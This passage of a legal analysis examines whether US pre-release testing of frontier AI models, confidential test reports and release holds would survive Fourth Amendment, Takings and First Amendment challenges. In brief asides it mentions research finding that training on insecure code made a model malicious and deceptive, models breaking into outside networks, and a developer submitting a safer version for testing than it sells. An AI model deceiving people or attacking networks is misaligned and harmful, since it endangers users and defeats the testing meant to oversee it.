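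Congress could change this, and *Burger* shows how quickly. New York enacted its law regulating vehicle dismantlers in 1973, added the inspection provision in 1979, and searched Burger's yard in 1982. The Court cared more about how thorough the rules were than how old they were. It also quoted its warning in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, that a test based on age alone would protect "new or emerging industries," including nuclear power, from warrantless inspection however dangerous they were. Supporters of AI inspections would rely heavily on that passage, because a model that can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen poses the sort of risk the Court had in mind.

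The opposing case has three parts, the first of which concerns danger. Sotomayor wrote that hotels, like nearly all businesses, can serve criminal ends without being "intrinsically dangerous." A developer would argue that the same is true of a general-purpose model, since most people use it for ordinary work. The strength of that argument would depend partly on which models the law covered. A statute limited to models that had shown a serious ability to carry out cyberattacks would fit the exception better than one covering every large model. But officials often want access to find out what a model can do, so they could not always tell beforehand which models met that limit.

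The second difficulty is that frontier AI is a branch of the software industry, which has no long history of government inspection. In *Burger*, the Court gave little weight to the age of the statute but considerable weight to the age of the trade. New York had regulated junk dealers for at least 140 years, and the Court treated vehicle dismantling as a new branch of that business. History also weakens the nuclear comparison, because the federal government controlled nuclear technology from the start and only later let private companies into it.

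The third objection is that an inspection law cannot create its own exception. If it could, a legislature could remove an industry's Fourth Amendment protection just by ordering inspections. Sotomayor remarked that Los Angeles "wisely" did not argue that an inspection law could do this. A law that also licensed developers, set security standards, required records and punished violations would be in a stronger position, since inspections would be one part of a system that developers had to comply with anyway, as they were in New York's regulation of junkyards.

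Even then, the government would have to show that going without a warrant was necessary. Surprise was important in *Burger* because stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly. Pre-release testing normally happens by appointment, and the model's weights will still be there a week later. A surprise visit could catch a developer that submitted a safer version than the one it planned to sell, but a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company, which preserves the surprise.

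The last condition, limits on discretion, is easier to meet. A rule that inspectors examine every covered model once in the 30 days before launch leaves little room for favoritism. Letting officials demand access "on request" has the same defect as the Los Angeles ordinance, which did not limit which hotels the police could inspect, or how often.

Congress would therefore gain little by relying on the exception. A quick hearing before an administrative law judge would delay the government by a few days and remove most of the Fourth Amendment risk. States have an added reason to provide a hearing, because their constitutions can be stricter. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court declined to follow *Burger* under the state constitution.

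Congress could also make inspection a condition of a license. In *See*, Justice White wrote that the Court did not question "licensing programs which require inspections prior to operating a business or marketing a product." A law could let a developer refuse an inspection without facing forced entry or a fine, but bar it from releasing the model until it agrees to one, much as the American AI Security Act would make NSA access a step toward release. White left challenges to such programs to be decided case by case under the general standard of reasonableness, and a court would want the inspection to relate to the dangers that justified the license.

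### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

A lawful search can still cause financial loss to a developer, whose most valuable property may be its secrets. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company challenged a law that let the EPA use and disclose safety data the company had submitted to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause, but that Monsanto's claim depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for material the company marked as a trade secret, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the statute specified how the EPA could use and disclose data, so Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted knowing those terms.

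An AI law could follow the later pesticide law by stating in advance who will see test results, logs and weights, but the government could not rely on notice alone. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court limited *Monsanto* to cases like the sale of dangerous pesticides. It held that permission to sell raisins was not a special government benefit that growers could be made to exchange for part of their crop. A developer would argue that releasing software is an ordinary business activity, like selling raisins. The government would compare a model with dangerous capabilities to a pesticide, and a narrow law would again help its case.

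Disclosure to outsiders is a greater danger to a developer than disclosure to the government, because test results kept in a secure government file retain most of their value as secrets, while weights published or given to a rival would lose nearly all of theirs. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could publish them. The companies objected mainly to publication, and a law that forbade it would have been much easier to defend.

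Under *Monsanto*, though, a court will generally not stop the federal government from collecting the data if developers can claim compensation later. A takings claim might therefore make a testing program more expensive without delaying any tests.

A developer could also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that this was a taking even though the organizers came and went, because it took away the farmers' right to exclude people. Federal testers working in a developer's offices for a month might look similar.

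The Court made an exception that probably covers required safety tests. The government may require access as a condition of certain benefits, such as a permit, if the condition is related to the reason for the permit and roughly proportionate to the risk. Chief Justice Roberts expected most health and safety inspections to meet this standard, and he gave inspections of pesticide makers and nuclear facilities as examples. A 30-day safety test fits that description. The exception would not let the government keep a permanent copy of the weights so that other agencies could use the model for free, because the government would then be taking the product for its own use.

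### Consent by contract

Consent removes most of these problems. Someone who voluntarily agrees to a search cannot later object that the government lacked a warrant, so CAISI can test models under its agreements without a subpoena, a hearing or proof that AI is a closely regulated industry.

The agreement sets the limits of a developer's consent, so a developer that agrees to let testers send prompts to a model has not agreed to let them copy the weights. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had accepted inspection of his accounts to get the government's business, and the Supreme Court held that he had given up his privacy in records related to those contracts. The Court vacated its judgment the following year, so the case is weaker authority than it looks, but it is sensible to limit the waiver to records related to the contracts. Under the same limit, a developer that sells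 one model to an agency and agrees to have it tested keeps its Fourth Amendment rights in the rest of its work.

Consent must also be voluntary. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a woman let officers search her house after they told her they had a warrant. The Court held that this was not consent, because she had only given in to a claim of legal authority. If officials told a developer that the law required access when it did not, the developer could argue that its agreement was not voluntary.

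Commercial pressure is harder to challenge. A company that accepts testing to win a large contract has made a business decision, even if it had little choice in practice. Pressure from export controls is an intermediate case. A developer that joined the voluntary framework under threat of a letter like Anthropic's might argue that its consent was coerced. The developer would need evidence that the threat was unlawful or aimed at something other than exports, because the government may generally make people choose between cooperating and facing the use of a power it actually has.

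A developer can usually withdraw consent before a search is finished. The agency's testers would then have to stop unless they had a warrant or another legal basis to continue, though the agency might still have remedies under the contract. The government would normally keep what the testers had already learned.

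## Does the First Amendment protect models and test reports?

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech and laws that force people to speak. A testing law could affect speech in different ways, depending on what the developer has to do:

- A ban on posting model weights stops a company from publishing a file.
- A ban on offering a hosted model keeps users from reading its answers.
- A duty to describe test results makes the company tell the government or the public something.

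A court could protect one of these activities and not the others. The First Amendment objection is weakest against a requirement only to run tests, because testing a model in private is more like crash-testing a car than like publishing.

A developer can show that a law burdens speech and still lose. Courts apply tests of different strictness, and the choice of test often decides the case.

### Computer code

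Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Federal rules treated posting them online as an export. He also worried that the rules might keep foreign students out of his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a license, but that an electronic copy could require one.

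In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge's ruling for the government. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The Commerce Department had recently changed its rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

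In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine that had posted a program for removing the copy protection from DVDs. They sued under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did rather than the information it conveyed to a reader.

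The court applied intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for a law that burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message. Under this test, the law must serve an important government interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that singles out speech for its subject or message normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way, and it rarely succeeds.

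The judges in *Corley* distinguished a program from a recipe because a recipe does nothing until someone reads it and acts on it, while a program can perform its task at the click of a mouse. On that reasoning, a model that breaks into networks on its own resembles the DVD-decryption program in that case, while one that explains how to grow a pathogen is closer to a recipe.

### Model weights

Weights are harder to call speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people do not use weights to express ideas to each other. A typical model has billions of weights, and even a skilled engineer cannot understand them by reading the numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes them, because the training process produces them.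 Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model, but not the resulting weights.

Rozenshtein rejects the argument, which a developer might make, that weights are speech because experts learn about a model by studying them, just as Junger's readers could learn from his code. He uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock is a good way to teach how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, the First Amendment would cover every object.

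The padlock example does not settle the matter. Nobody can read a music file either, yet a ban on distributing one would restrict music. The *Corley* court said that a novel written in ones and zeros would deserve the same protection as one in English. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although neither is speech. A developer could likewise argue that a law against distributing a model's weights restricts the text the model produces.

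Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban a video game just because nobody can read its code, and that a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. But he answers that most people use models through the cloud and do not need the weights. This is less convincing for a model that its developer offers only as a download.

The government could also point out that a music file reproduces something an artist performed, while weights generate text that nobody has written yet. Whether the First Amendment protects the weights may therefore depend on whether it protects the model's answers.

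### A hosted model's answers

After the June 2026 export directive against Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that "code is still speech." EFF had represented the programmer in *Bernstein*, another encryption case of the 1990s. That argument fits the directive poorly because Anthropic's customers received the model's answers, not its code. EFF's other argument, that people need access to tools like these to communicate freely, fits better. EFF also accepts that cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation if the rules are rational and evenhanded.

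Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, give a legal basis for the argument about access. They agree that an AI program has no rights of its own. They find it hard to say whether a developer speaks through its model, since developers often cannot predict what it will write. They mainly argue that users have a right to receive information, even from a source without rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the recipient asked for it. Users also write with AI, so Volokh and colleagues compare a model to a camera or a voice recorder.

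Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that a model's answer is not the speech of its developer, its user or the company. In his view, it isn't the developer's because a developer designs a model to write almost anything, including opinions the developer would reject. It isn't the user's because she asks a question to get something other than her own thoughts. It isn't the company's because a company's speech rights come from those of its people. Salib accepts that users have an interest in a model's answers but thinks the First Amendment protects that interest less strongly than a speaker's.

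Salib offers two other ways to classify the answers. A court could treat users as listening to a speaker who has no First Amendment rights, and uphold a restriction that has a legitimate purpose. For this approach, he relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government refuse to admit a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. A court could also treat the model as a tool for speech and apply intermediate scrutiny.

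*Lamont* seriously weakens the comparison with *Mandel*, because the recipients of the mail won even though the sender was a foreign government. *Mandel* also involved immigration, where courts give the government unusual freedom. A chatbot's answer is more like the mail in *Lamont* than the visitor in *Mandel*, so comparing the chatbot to a tool gives a testing law a safer defense.

Salib wants a more lenient test because full protection could make safety laws hard to enforce. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of crime only if it is meant to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Pre-release tests look for dangers long before any harm is imminent. But even if AI answers were protected, they would not be immune from all regulation. Volokh (2024) explains in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that the existing exceptions for speech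 such as defamation would still apply.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's answers came from a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, claiming that conversations with one of its chatbots had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, comparing its chatbots to characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

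On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." But she left the question open, writing that she was "not prepared" to do so "at this stage," and she let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, as the Free Speech Center reports. Her order therefore leaves room for the main argument of Volokh and colleagues.

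FIRE, a free speech group, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The order does not bind other courts, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. The case also concerned compensation for a death, not a rule about releasing models. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a language model's answers are speech.

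### Safeguards as editorial choices

A developer might also claim protection for its choices in shaping a model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full scope. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards. Paradis (2024) says this part of the opinion has at least the form of guidance.

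Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same reasoning to AI companies when they choose training data, set goals for a model's behavior and design its safeguards. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the possible objection that users may not take a safeguard, such as one that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual, as a message.

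*Moody* also leaves room for doubt. The majority did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove.

A law that requires only tests would not interfere with a developer's choices, so *Moody* would be of little help in challenging it. The case would be more useful against a law that kept a model off the market until the developer changed how the model answers political questions. A law requiring safeguards against cyberattacks would be easier to defend, because its purpose is to prevent break-ins.

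The reason for a restriction also mattered in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required TikTok to separate from its Chinese owner or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny because Congress's reason for the law, keeping China from collecting Americans' data, was unrelated to the videos' content. The government could therefore restrict an entire service that people used for speech. It could use the same reasoning to defend a hold on a model's release meant to prevent automated hacking.

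### When the government can require a statement

The rules are different when a law requires a company to say something. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose that possibility. Under *Zauderer*, the government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

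*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that rule. California required licensed clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free and low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. But the Court did not question long-accepted safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

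In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered another California law, which required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The companies sent the reports to the state attorney general, who published them. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional, because it made each company reveal its opinions on contested political questions.

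xAI is now testing these limits in a challenge to California's AB 2013. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training data that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law during the case, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports.

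xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the level of scrutiny is in dispute, according to Lawfare. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports California on the First Amendment claim. It argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The appeal was still pending in July, when CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year.

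### Confidential reports to an agency

A confidential report is easier to defend than a public statement, because the company does not have to deliver the government's message to its customers. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment firm objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission what it owned. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the firm's First Amendment claim against reporting to the agency, noting that the public was not the audience. It compared the requirement to the many routine reports that government depends on. The court did not decide whether the agency could publish the information.

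Confidentiality does not remove every objection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities give California the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names private, but nearly 2,000 confidential filings had appeared on its website. Although the case was about freedom of association, and test results do not reveal anyone's political allies, it shows that a court may look at how well an agency actually keeps secrets.

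The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer comparison. California required online companies to write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to give those reports to the attorney general on request. The court found the requirement probably unconstitutional even though the reports were confidential. It objected that the state was making companies give opinions about harmful speech and act as its censors. The court suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

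### A duty to file red-team results

A law on red-team results would be easiest to defend if it asked for facts about a defined danger, as the 2023 reporting duty largely did. A future law could be more or less vulnerable depending on its wording:

| What the developer must do | Likely test | Government's chances |
|---|---|---|
| Tell CAISI in confidence how many of 200 cyberattack tasks the model completed | Lenient review, as in *Full Value Advisors* | Strong |
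| Publish the same number | *Zauderer*, if the court treats the number as uncontroversial product information | Fairly good |
| Tell CAISI in confidence whether the company thinks the model is too dangerous to release | Unsettled | Better for a defined physical danger than for harmful speech |
| Publish a government-written warning that the model endangers the public | Possibly strict scrutiny | Poor if experts dispute the warning |

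The first duty requires a count that someone else can check. The government would choose the tests, so any judgment they reflect about which risks matter would be the government's. A developer could still object to the tests on the ground that they reflect such a judgment, but it would be free to criticize them in public. The report could also include the test conditions, so the developer would not have to give officials a number it considered misleading.

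A developer might use *NetChoice v. Bonta* to argue that a test for biological weapons risks is also a report on harmful speech, because testers read the model's answers. The government could reply that it is measuring whether the model helps someone make a weapon, not whether its ideas are offensive. That reply would not work for a required report on a model's political bias, which would look much more like the reports in *X Corp.*

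State requirements to publish information are somewhat more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A developer could argue that the risk frameworks and assessment summaries it must publish under California's SB 53 are opinions, and that *Zauderer* does not apply because the documents are not advertisements. California could answer that each company chooses its own standards and describes its own product. Preventing mass deaths is also much less politically divisive than defining hate speech. No court appears to have ruled on SB 53's publication requirements.

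### What this means for a release hold

Whether the government can delay a model's release depends on how a court classifies the model's weights and answers. The cases on required statements do not settle this, because a delay restricts distribution instead of requiring a statement.

If a court decided that releasing a model is not speech and does not burden anyone else's speech, the prior-restraint objection would not arise. The hold would be an ordinary business regulation that needs no special justification under the First Amendment. The developer could still argue that officials lacked statutory authority or had used unfair procedures.

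A court that treated the model as a tool for speech would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government could defend a 30-day hold by showing that the tests address a serious danger and need that much time. Users would still have older models and other ways to write. An open-ended hold would be harder to justify, especially if the agency lacked the staff to finish its tests.

If the model's answers have full First Amendment protection, or if releasing the model is an editorial choice, the developer can argue that the hold on release stops speech before it occurs. The government would then also have to defend the hold against the claim that it is a prior restraint.

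First Amendment protection might differ for open-weight and hosted models. A court could agree with Rozenshtein about weights and with Volokh and colleagues about answers. Congress might then find it easier to delay the release of open weights, which nobody can recall, than the launch of a hosted chatbot, which its developer can switch off.

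## Would a release hold be an unlawful prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it occurs. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional. If a court treated the release of a model as speech, a hold could still survive, but that would depend as much on its deadline, its standard and the developer's access to a judge as on the danger it addressed.

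### Why courts distrust restraint before speech

To punish someone for speech, the government must persuade a court that particular words broke the law, and by then the public has heard them. A prior restraint keeps the words from the public based on a prediction, and an official can block many publications more easily than prosecute one. Under *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), a judge can also usually punish people for disobeying an injunction even if it was unconstitutional, whereas people charged under a statute can challenge the statute in their defense.

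In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a Minneapolis newspaper, The Saturday Press, accused local officials of protecting gangsters. A state law treated "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances, and a judge permanently barred the publishers from publishing another such newspaper. The Supreme Court reversed, 5 to 4. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that officials could sue for libel, but that making publishers satisfy a judge before they printed again was "the essence of censorship." He allowed for exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from revealing when troop ships would sail in wartime.

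Forty years later, The New York Times and The Washington Post obtained a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the government asked the courts to stop them from publishing it. The newspapers won the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), 6 to 3. The Court's short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers usually quote the standard from Justice Stewart's concurrence, which Justice White joined. Stewart could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people."

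Justice Brennan, writing only for himself, would have required proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troop ship at sea. He also objected to the temporary orders that had stopped the Times for about two weeks while judges studied the government's claims. Justice White left open whether the government might win if it had express and suitably limited authorization from Congress, which it did not.

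A routine release hold could rarely meet Stewart's standard. Officials would apply it to every covered model to find out whether the model was dangerous, so they could not prove beforehand that a particular release would cause harm. Brennan's objection to temporary orders is also a problem, because a testing period likewise delays release while the government looks for danger. An emergency order against a model that had already broken into outside networks would come closer to meeting Stewart's standard. To defend a hold on every covered model, the government would need a court to apply a less demanding standard.

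### Rules for licensing schemes

Maryland once required theaters to submit every film to a state board before showing it. In 1962 Baltimore theater owner Ronald Freedman showed a French film about the 1916 Irish revolution without submitting it, and the state convicted him for it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film was unobjectionable and Freedman was trying to force a test of the law.

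The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It did not forbid states to review films in advance, but it required three safeguards:

1. The censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.
2. Within a short, specified period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the judge rules must only preserve the existing situation, for as short a time as sound judicial procedure allows.
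3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law provided none of these. It set no deadline for the board, and an exhibitor who disagreed had to start the court case.

The Court has since relaxed the rules for some licenses. *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004) involved a Colorado city that licensed adult businesses under neutral criteria that left officials little discretion. The Court held that the city did not need special court procedures, as long as judges decided cases promptly under the ordinary ones.

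The Court went further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), unanimously holding that *Freedman* did not apply to a content-neutral permit rule. Chicago required permits for park events with more than 50 people, and advocates of legal marijuana objected after the city denied some of their applications. The rule was content-neutral because officials were managing the use of a public space and did not consider what anyone planned to say. The ordinance still needed adequate standards and effective court review. It had both, with 13 specified grounds for refusal, a 28-day limit for decisions and a right to written reasons.

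Most holds would resemble the film licensing in *Freedman* more closely than the park permits in *Thomas*, though the government would much prefer *Thomas*. A city requires permits partly because two rallies cannot use the same lawn at once, and a company launching a chatbot on its own servers creates no such conflict. Reviewers testing for weapons risks would also read the model's answers and judge them by their subject.

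### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It." Its author, Howard Morland, had worked out much of the bomb's design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The government learned of the draft and asked the magazine to remove some technical material. When the editors refused, the government sued.

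The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which authorizes injunctions and treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order and then, on March 26, a preliminary injunction. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, from technical information about a weapon, and noted that Congress had passed a statute for this situation. He accepted that the article would not let a private person build a bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. Given the harm a mistake could do, he concluded that the government had met Stewart's standard.

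The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper called the Madison Press Connection published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive printed the article in November.

*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is the best precedent for restraining dangerous technical information, but it carries little legal weight. It was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed it. The government also had advantages it would lack with a new AI model. It had read the article and could identify the passages it wanted removed, and nobody doubted how destructive a hydrogen bomb could be.

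Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent allows a restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. They wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated any destructive power. The government has had better evidence since July 2026, when one developer's models broke into Hugging Face, but that attack does not prove that releasing another model would surely cause irreparable damage.

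### The encryption case

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while a graduate student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, and to discuss both with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed a license, because its rules classed encryption software as a weapon. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, the same regulations that Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026.

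In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2 to 1 for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, so requiring a license to post it was a prior restraint. It also found that the rules lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. Officials could refuse a license whenever they considered an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and an applicant could not challenge the final refusal in court. The dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a way to control a computer.

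Later that year the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. Commerce loosened its encryption rules soon afterward, and the court never issued a replacement opinion. The panel's opinion is therefore not precedent, although another judge could find its reasoning persuasive. It would also have been of limited help to AI developers. The majority did not extend its ruling to object code, the form that computers run, and Mark and Scher think model weights resemble object code more than they resemble Snuffle.

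The panel's criticism of the procedures is more useful than its view of code. EFF made a similar complaint about the June directive, arguing that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them unilaterally and without clear standards. The current export statute also largely excludes ordinary judicial review, so a license requirement for publishing a model might have many of the same defects the panel found.

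### What a model does and what it says

A developer objecting to a hold would combine these cases. Officials would decide when the public could use a model, as Maryland's board did with films, without anyone having proved the model harmful. Like the order against The Saturday Press, the hold would block words that did not yet exist, most of them harmless. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues for strict scrutiny, a test the government seldom passes.

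The government would answer that it is regulating what a model does, not the ideas it expresses. Courts have often accepted this argument for software. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit let a federal agency require a company to register because its program told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The company had urged customers to follow the program without using their own judgment, and the court did not treat instructions used so mechanically as protected speech. An AI system that finds a weakness in a network and breaks in by itself involves even less human judgment.

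The reply is much weaker for chemical and biological weapons, because a model's instructions for making them, like the recipe in *Corley*, do nothing until someone acts on them. Mark and Scher hope courts will treat tests for dangerous conduct as content-neutral. But they accept that instructions for a biological weapon would still be speech, and that rules aimed at such text would probably face strict scrutiny.

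In court, a developer could also cite research finding that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. If a small change in training can alter a model this broadly, an official who demands a safeguard against one danger may unintentionally change what the model writes on other subjects. A court could accept some incidental effect, but it might ask whether a filter outside the model would protect against the danger equally well.

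For weapons instructions, the government might still win under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this makes it easier for the government to rely on speculative harms. But the Court stressed that the ban covered only work done with or for listed groups and left people free to speak independently, and a public launch is not coordinated with terrorists. *Holder* helps show that the government's interest is compelling, but it gives less support to a hold on everything a model can write.

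### Drugs and other products that wait

The government could argue that a release hold is like drug approval, which most people do not think of as censorship, because a model is also a product whose risks buyers cannot judge for themselves. The government's best example may be diagnostic software, which the Food and Drug Administration already reviews before sale even though the software's output is information.

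The comparison to drugs assumes the point in dispute, because a pill does not communicate anything. Courts have applied the First Amendment when officials tried to control speech about drugs. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), an appeals court threw out a salesman's conviction for promoting a drug for unapproved uses. Diagnostic software is more like a model, but it does one job, and the agency checks whether it does that job accurately. A general-purpose model also writes essays and discusses elections, so delaying its release affects far more speech.

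Licensing of professional advice may be a better comparison than drug regulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Securities and Exchange Commission tried to stop an unregistered investment adviser from publishing newsletters. He won because the Court read the statute to exclude newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. Three justices would have ruled for him under the First Amendment. A hosted model answers each user individually, so the government could compare it to a personal adviser who needs a license. The comparison would be strongest for a model sold to give financial or medical advice.

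### *TikTok v. Garland*

The government's most useful modern precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that gave TikTok's Chinese owner 270 days to sell the app or have it banned. Although a ban would have stopped some 170 million Americans from speaking on the app, the Court did not require *Freedman*'s safeguards. It also gave substantial respect to Congress's predictions about what China might do with Americans' data. A government defending an AI hold would want the same respect for its predictions about untested models.

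But TikTok's owner could comply with the law by selling the app, whatever its videos contained, and no official had to review or approve them. A developer could satisfy a hold only after reviewers had examined what the model does and, for some risks, what it writes. The justices also described their ruling as narrow and emphasized that a foreign adversary controlled the company, which would not be true of an American developer.

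*TikTok* would therefore offer much weaker support for a hold that lasts until reviewers approve of a model's answers than for one aimed at automated hacking. If a statute included both, a careful court might uphold the hacking hold and strike down the other.

### Testing a review clock

The NSA's review clock in the American AI Security Act shows how these rules would work in practice.

Courts have considered several other clocks:

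| Scheme | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago park permits (*Thomas*) | Up to 28 days for a decision | Upheld as content-neutral |
| Chicago film licenses (*Teitel*) | 50 to 57 days before the city went to court | Struck down |
| Customs seizures of obscene material (*Thirty-Seven Photographs*) | 14 days to start a court case, 60 days to finish it | Limits the Court read into the statute |
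| Encryption exports (*Bernstein*) | 90 days, but none for the president | Struck down, opinion withdrawn |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Not yet law |

The bill would let a developer launch if the NSA missed its deadline. This addresses one of the main concerns in *Freedman*, because an overworked or hostile agency could not block a model by doing nothing.

The length of the hold is harder to defend. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days of administrative review was too long, and the bill's maximum is 60. The government could argue that testers may need weeks to learn what a model can do, while a censor can watch a film in an evening. That would help justify the first 30 days. To extend the hold, the agency should have to explain what it still needs to test.

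Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model on June 1, the agency extends its review to July 31, and on July 20 it recommends that the model refuse more questions about chemistry. The developer thinks this would ruin the model for honest chemists. The agency met its deadline, so release by default would not help, and the developer generally could not launch until it made the change. *Freedman* would require the NSA to go to a judge by July 31 and prove its case. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 describes such a step. If the bill left the matter to ordinary administrative law, the developer would have to sue and show that the agency had acted unlawfully, and it might wait months for a final ruling.

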